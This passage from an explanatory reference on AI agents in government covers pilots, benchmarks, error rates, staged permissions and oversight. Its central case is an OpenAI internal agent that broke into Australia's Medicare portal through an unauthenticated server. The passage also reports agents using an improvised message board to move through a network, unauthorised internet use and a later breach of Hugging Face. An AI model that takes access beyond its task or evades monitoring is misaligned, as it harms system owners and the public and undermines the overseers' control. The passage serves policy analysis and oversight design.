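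- **What remains.** Any code, data or offshoots that other teams can use, such as DBT Assist.
- **Conditions for another attempt.** Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write these down, because several of their respondents expected to return to an abandoned project.

For Aigent, the test results might simply be a count of how many summaries, out of 200 checked against the full files, left out important medical evidence. Amsterdam released much more about Smart Check, including error counts for different groups of applicants, so a government can publish detailed results without publishing anyone's file.

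A report also needs to cover the people who relied on the tool while it was running. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations did not review the decisions their abandoned systems had influenced. New York could hardly have traced every business owner who asked about tips, but it could have used the chatbot's last page to list the known wrong answers and the correct rules. Instead, the page sent visitors to the city's main website.

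## AI agents in government, 2025 to 2026

The office assistants and chatbots in the recent trials produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. An AI agent takes some of the next steps itself, such as changing a record or issuing a document. Governments began offering agents to staff and the public in 2025, but one of the best-documented incidents so far involved an agent operated by the American company OpenAI, not by a government. In June 2026 it broke into an Australian government server while researching medical spending.

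### What governments have announced

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Diia.AI, an assistant on the state's online services portal, as an open beta in September 2025. A user who asks for an income certificate in the chat receives it there, apparently without an official approving each request. The agent completes a transaction, but the risk is low because it only gives users their own existing state records and decides nothing about their taxes or benefits. If the certificate covers the wrong year, the user can see the mistake and ask again.

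In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration gave all employees the option of using AI agents for work such as managing meetings, reviewing products before they go on sale and carrying out inspections. The agency said the tools came with guidelines that included human oversight, which could mean anything from an official approving each step to one briefly checking the finished document.

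In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would help the British government build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the main government website. The plan was for it to serve job seekers first, guiding them through government services as well as answering their questions.

Only the Ukrainian announcement described a service that the public could already use. The American one described employees' access to agents, which does not show how many employees use them or for what. The British one described a plan. None of the three compared an agent's results with existing staff's. To learn from these projects, another agency would need to know how many tasks the agent completed correctly and which actions it could take without human approval.

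### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, operates it and publishes Medicare statistics through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

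The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare portal and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without requiring an account or password.

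In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The incident was not part of a government pilot. No Australian official had chosen the agent, set its permissions or agreed to a test, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

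According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. The test file did no harm, but it shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen passwords, patient records or other personal information, had deleted anything, or had kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct effects as minor.

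Services Australia did not learn of the breach for almost three months, and it took longer still for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
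| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident only when it searched back through billions of training and evaluation runs. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He now thinks it is better to give notice even with partial information. He is surely right in this case, because the weakness was still there in September and a criminal could have used it. OpenAI could have warned the agency in August and kept investigating.

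The government was also slow, though by days rather than weeks. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began to verify it after the weekend. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might never have noticed the intrusion by itself, and said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

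### What Australia did next

The Australian government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also began a rapid review. Under the review's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, officials were to examine whether existing laws, responsibilities and reporting arrangements suited an incident caused by AI.

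On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a new regulator that could penalise AI companies if they breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

Some of the recommendations are less definite than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Another is to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

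A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours of the day it recorded it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A reporting duty therefore also needs a duty to monitor agents while they run, and an official contact who reads the report immediately.

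The government has not published the review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Nobody outside the government can check this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that Services Australia learned about the intrusion from the company responsible.

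### What benchmarks can tell an agency

An agency that wants to run its own agent needs to know whether the agent can do the work. Published benchmarks are of limited help. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed roughly 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all their criteria: realistic tasks, whole processes, relevance to the public sector, and figures on cost and fairness. Only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector, and these covered subjects such as courts, climate finance and logistics. One agent can cost many times as much as another to do the same task, but only 20.7% of the benchmark papers reported cost. Only 1.9% reported fairness, and just one paper reported both.

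The researchers used a language model to classify the papers and tested it on 54 that they had labelled by hand. It did badly at recognising process-based benchmarks. Its agreement with people was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.6 is conventionally called moderate. The model put 27.3% of papers in this category, compared with 8.8% for people.

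Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the model is unlikely to have overlooked a complete benchmark because it was generally more lenient than people. It was more lenient about processes and realism, but stricter about public-sector relevance, accepting 15.2% of papers where people accepted 23.5%, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main finding is still fairly safe, because so few papers reported both cost and fairness, and the model's ratings on those two criteria agreed well with people's.

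Testing the whole process is especially important for agents. A benchmark for the change-of-address agent described at the start of this reference might test whether it recalculates the housing supplement correctly, but not whether it found the right record among three people called J. Smith. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research on the Dutch benefits and Michigan cases that found a similar overemphasis on the decision itself and neglect of the steps before and after it.

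A general benchmark can help rule out unsuitable agents. WorkArena, for instance, tests agents on routine office software, and an agent that fails those tests is unlikely to manage a benefits system. But a good score would not show that the agent can handle a particular office's records and rules.

### Official guidance on agents

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, one of the earliest official documents written specifically for agents. It is voluntary and applies to organisations in general, not only public bodies. Its advice covers four matters that an agency would have to settle before giving an agent access to real records:

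| Matter | What the framework recommends |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Choose suitable tasks, and give the agent access only to the tools and data it needs |
| Approval | Decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, particularly those with high stakes or that nobody can undo |
| Logs and monitoring | Test agents before release, introduce them gradually and keep monitoring them |
| Responsibility | Keep people accountable for what the agent does, and tell users what it can do |

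Permissions work best if the computer system enforces them. An agent told not to change bank details could still change them, unless its account lacks the right to edit them. The agent also needs its own account. If it works through a caseworker's account, the log will show that the caseworker changed an address, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether the caseworker or the agent did it.

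Logs help only if someone reads them in time. OpenAI's records eventually allowed it to reconstruct the Medicare breach, but it took almost eight weeks to find the incident in them. An agency could set alerts for a few unusual events, such as an agent contacting a system outside its task or opening hundreds of files in an hour.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* recommends that organisations make a named executive accountable for the risks from attackers who use AI and from the organisation's own use of it. The advice is mainly about defence against attacks, but it suits agents too, because several teams may each control one part of the process. Robodebt had an identifiable department head throughout, yet people still found it easy to avoid asking whether the scheme was lawful. The executive would therefore also need a duty to answer specific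 questions in writing, including what legal authority the agent's actions have.

### How mistakes add up

An agent can be reliable at each step and still make mistakes in many cases. If it completes a step correctly with probability *r*, and the steps are independent, the share of cases with at least one mistake after *n* steps is

1 − *r*ⁿ.

With 20 steps at 99% reliability, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An office with 10,000 cases would have roughly 1,800 with a mistake. The result changes quickly with the length of the task and the reliability of the agent:

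| Reliability of each step | Faulty cases in 10,000 after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 490 | 1,820 | 3,950 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 200 | 490 |
| 99.95% | 25 | 100 | 250 |

Real agents will not follow this formula exactly. They can notice some of their own mistakes, and if the agent in the example corrected half of them, the number of faulty cases after 20 steps would fall to about 950. Mistakes also tend to cluster in difficult cases. The 10,000 cases contain 200,000 steps and therefore about 2,000 mistakes. If those all fell in 500 badly documented cases, with four in each, the other 9,500 would be correct. But all the mistakes would then affect the people in those 500 cases, who may be the least able to get them corrected.

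Unlike random errors, a wrong rule affects every case it is applied to. Robodebt used the same faulty method of averaging people's incomes every time the conditions arose. An agent with a wrong instruction would also repeat the error, even if it performed every step perfectly. Suppose an office tells its agent to use yearly income where the law requires monthly income, and this gives the wrong result for 30% of people. If the agent applies the rule to 10,000 cases at once, it harms 3,000 people.

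One official working full-time would need about 833 hours, or five and a half months, to review all 10,000 cases at five minutes each. If reviewers caught 80% of the 1,800 random mistakes, 360 would remain. But they might catch none of the 3,000 wrong results if they checked only that the agent had followed its instructions.

Recalculating ten randomly chosen cases from the payslips and the law would probably expose the wrong rule. If 30% of cases are affected, the chance that at least one of the ten is affected is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. At an hour each, the checks take ten hours. Rarer faults need more checks, about 300 for a fault that affects 1% of people. An office with limited time should therefore do a few thorough, independent checks before doing thousands of quick ones.

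Quick review also becomes harder as the agent improves. At 99.95% reliability, a reviewer would see one faulty case in 100, or about one per working day. The earlier evidence on human review gives reason to doubt that an official with a large backlog would stay alert for it.

### Testing an agent before it acts

Shadow mode works less well for an agent than for a risk score, because it blocks the agent from making changes that its later steps depend on. An office can instead give the agent a separate copy of its records and simulated versions of the outside systems it would contact. The agent can then change an address, read the updated record and send a letter that nobody receives.

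The copy costs money to build and contains personal data that the office has to protect. Staff also have to check the results, which would take 125 hours for 500 cases at 15 minutes each. Amsterdam's work on Smart Check suggests the expense is worthwhile, because its first test found bias before the model could refer anyone for investigation.

The office also needs to know the error rate of the staff who do the work now. It could take 500 cases that staff have completed, mix them with the agent's, and have assessors check them all without knowing which are which. This would take another 125 hours. If the agent made mistakes in 18% of cases and staff in 12%, the difference would be 6 percentage points, give or take about 4.4, which is enough to conclude that staff did better. The Australian securities regulator's summary trial shows the value of this comparison.

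Once the agent is in use, the office should measure whether people got the right result, not only how many cases the agent closed. Robodebt's pilot and the main British Copilot trial both lacked such a measure. For the change of address, useful measures would include how many letters came back, how many residents had to contact the council again and whether residents' supplements were accurate three months later. Waiting three months delays the decision to expand the agent, and the office also has to collect the same figures for cases that staff handled. But without these measures, it may count a badly handled case as time saved.

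### Permissions, reversal and stop rules

An office does not have to choose between an agent that only makes suggestions and one that runs the whole process. It could widen the agent's permissions in stages:

| Stage | What the address agent may do alone | What an official approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the record and draft the changes | Every change and letter |
| 2 | Change the address and send a confirmation | Any change to the housing supplement |
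| 3 | Increase a supplement up to a set amount | Reductions, debts and larger increases |

The office would move to the next stage only if the error rate measured at the current stage was acceptable. This delays the savings, and each stage needs its own test because an agent that drafts well may still act at the wrong time. Robodebt is a strong argument for going slowly, because the department expanded so fast that it had sent many letters before it could learn much from the responses.

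The stages also separate actions by how easily the office can reverse them. The office can restore an old address in a minute if the system keeps the previous entry, but it cannot recall a confidential letter sent to a stranger. Stopping a benefit is only partly reversible, because the office can pay the money later but the recipient may have missed the rent by then. The Robodebt refunds, for example, could not undo years of fear or the damage to families.

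Delaying actions can make more of them reversible. The agent could tell the resident about a reduction immediately but schedule it for ten working days later, which gives the resident time to object. Some overpayments would then continue for two more weeks. If 400 people are overpaid by an average of $30 a week, this comes to $24,000, and the council may not recover all of it.

Even a careful office needs a rule for when to pause an agent. Suppose staff check 500 of the agent's cases and pause it if five or more contain a serious error. They would pause it about 97% of the time if its true error rate were 2%, but also about 11% of the time, by chance, if the rate were an acceptable 0.5%. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but make the office more likely to miss a dangerous agent.

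The rule also has to cover single events too serious to wait for a count, such as an agent entering a system without permission. OpenAI's experience shows why staff should settle this in advance. On 27 June 2026, eight days after the Medicare breach, a monitoring tool alerted the company to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, a team had seen the message board and had also seen agents using the internet without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

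Nobody can be sure that a pause on 27 June would have prevented the July breach, and it would have been too late for the Medicare portal. But the staff on call had to make a hard judgement on the spot about whether an odd-looking alert justified interrupting an evaluation. They would not have had to make it if there had been a rule that unauthorised movement through a network always stops the run. Such a rule would also interrupt some runs that turn out to have been harmless.

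### Notice, appeals and the next case

People can contest an agent's action only if they know about it. A useful notice would list what the agent changed, what information it used, when the change takes effect and how to reach someone who can reverse it. The Hague court's ruling on SyRI supports such notices. An office that already sends confirmation letters can add this information with little extra work. Appeals take more work. If 2% of 10,000 people appeal and each appeal takes two hours, staff need 400 hours.

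A low number of appeals does not prove that the agent works. In the example with 1,800 faulty cases, 200 appeals would reveal at most a ninth of them. Some people will not notice a mistake, others will assume the computer is right, and people may never complain about a mistake in their favour. The office therefore still needs to check random cases regularly.

After every successful appeal, the office should also decide whether the same fault could affect other people. If the agent misread one unusual document, the office can correct that case alone. If the agent applied a rule that a tribunal has rejected, the office should pause that step, find similar cases, and either change the rule or ask a court to settle the law. This costs much more than paying one claimant, but the department behind Robodebt lost hundreds of tribunal cases without changing its method, and an agent could repeat such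 an error far faster than officials can hear appeals.

### The case for moving faster

People who want faster adoption can fairly object that these lessons come from old systems. The model in the Australian summary trial dates from 2023, and the agents available in December 2026 are far more capable. The arithmetic partly supports them. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.95% cuts the number of faulty cases in the 20-step example from 1,820 to 100. An office that still had staff quickly check every case would spend 833 hours to find those 100, when it could use the time for appeals or for people with complicated problems.

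Better models are less helpful when the rule itself is wrong. A capable agent might notice that its instructions conflict with the law and tell somebody, which would be an advantage over Robodebt's software. But government lawyers noticed the conflict in 2014, and the scheme went ahead anyway. Greater capability can also create new risks. The problem in the Medicare case arose because the agent found a way to obtain data, which a weaker system would probably not have done. Old test scores are therefore a poor guide to a new agent's performance, but the reasons for testing it and limiting its access remain.

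Delay also harms people, and officials who argue for caution do not always count this. Suppose an office receives 2,500 claims a month and an agent would shorten the wait for each by two weeks. Testing the agent for four months would make 10,000 people wait two weeks longer, a total of 20,000 weeks. If the agent would give 1,800 of them a wrong result that staff would have avoided, and each mistake takes 12 weeks to correct, skipping the test would add 21,600 weeks of delay, so the two harms are about equal. If the agent would make only 200 such mistakes, they would add 2,400 weeks, and the four-month test would do more harm than good.

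The office still needs to test the agent because it does not know the error rate beforehand, but the test should be short, with the test copy and the staff figures ready before the agent arrives. The office can also start with decisions where speed helps people most and mistakes harm them least. It could let the agent approve straightforward claims while staff continue to handle refusals and debts. Nobody would lose a benefit because of the agent, but some ineligible people would get money, so the office would have to limit the amounts and check a sample.

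A third view is that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on what the models can do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), though they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks with checkable answers and how well it does open-ended ones. An address change is mostly checkable, while deciding whether to give a family in difficulty more time to repay a debt is not.

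The British review of the AI Exemplars fits this view, since procurement, contracts and poor data held those projects back. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, testing an agent may delay deployment less than it seems to, because the office will need those months anyway to correct its records and train its staff. It would also make sense to spend more on reliable records and a working appeals process, which remain useful when the office replaces the model.

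The Medicare breach is an exception to this argument because no Australian institution had to adopt anything for the agent to reach the portal. A government can decide how quickly to introduce its own agents but has much less control over when other people's agents find weaknesses in its old servers. Services Australia could be very cautious about using agents in its benefit offices and still need to repair its public websites quickly.
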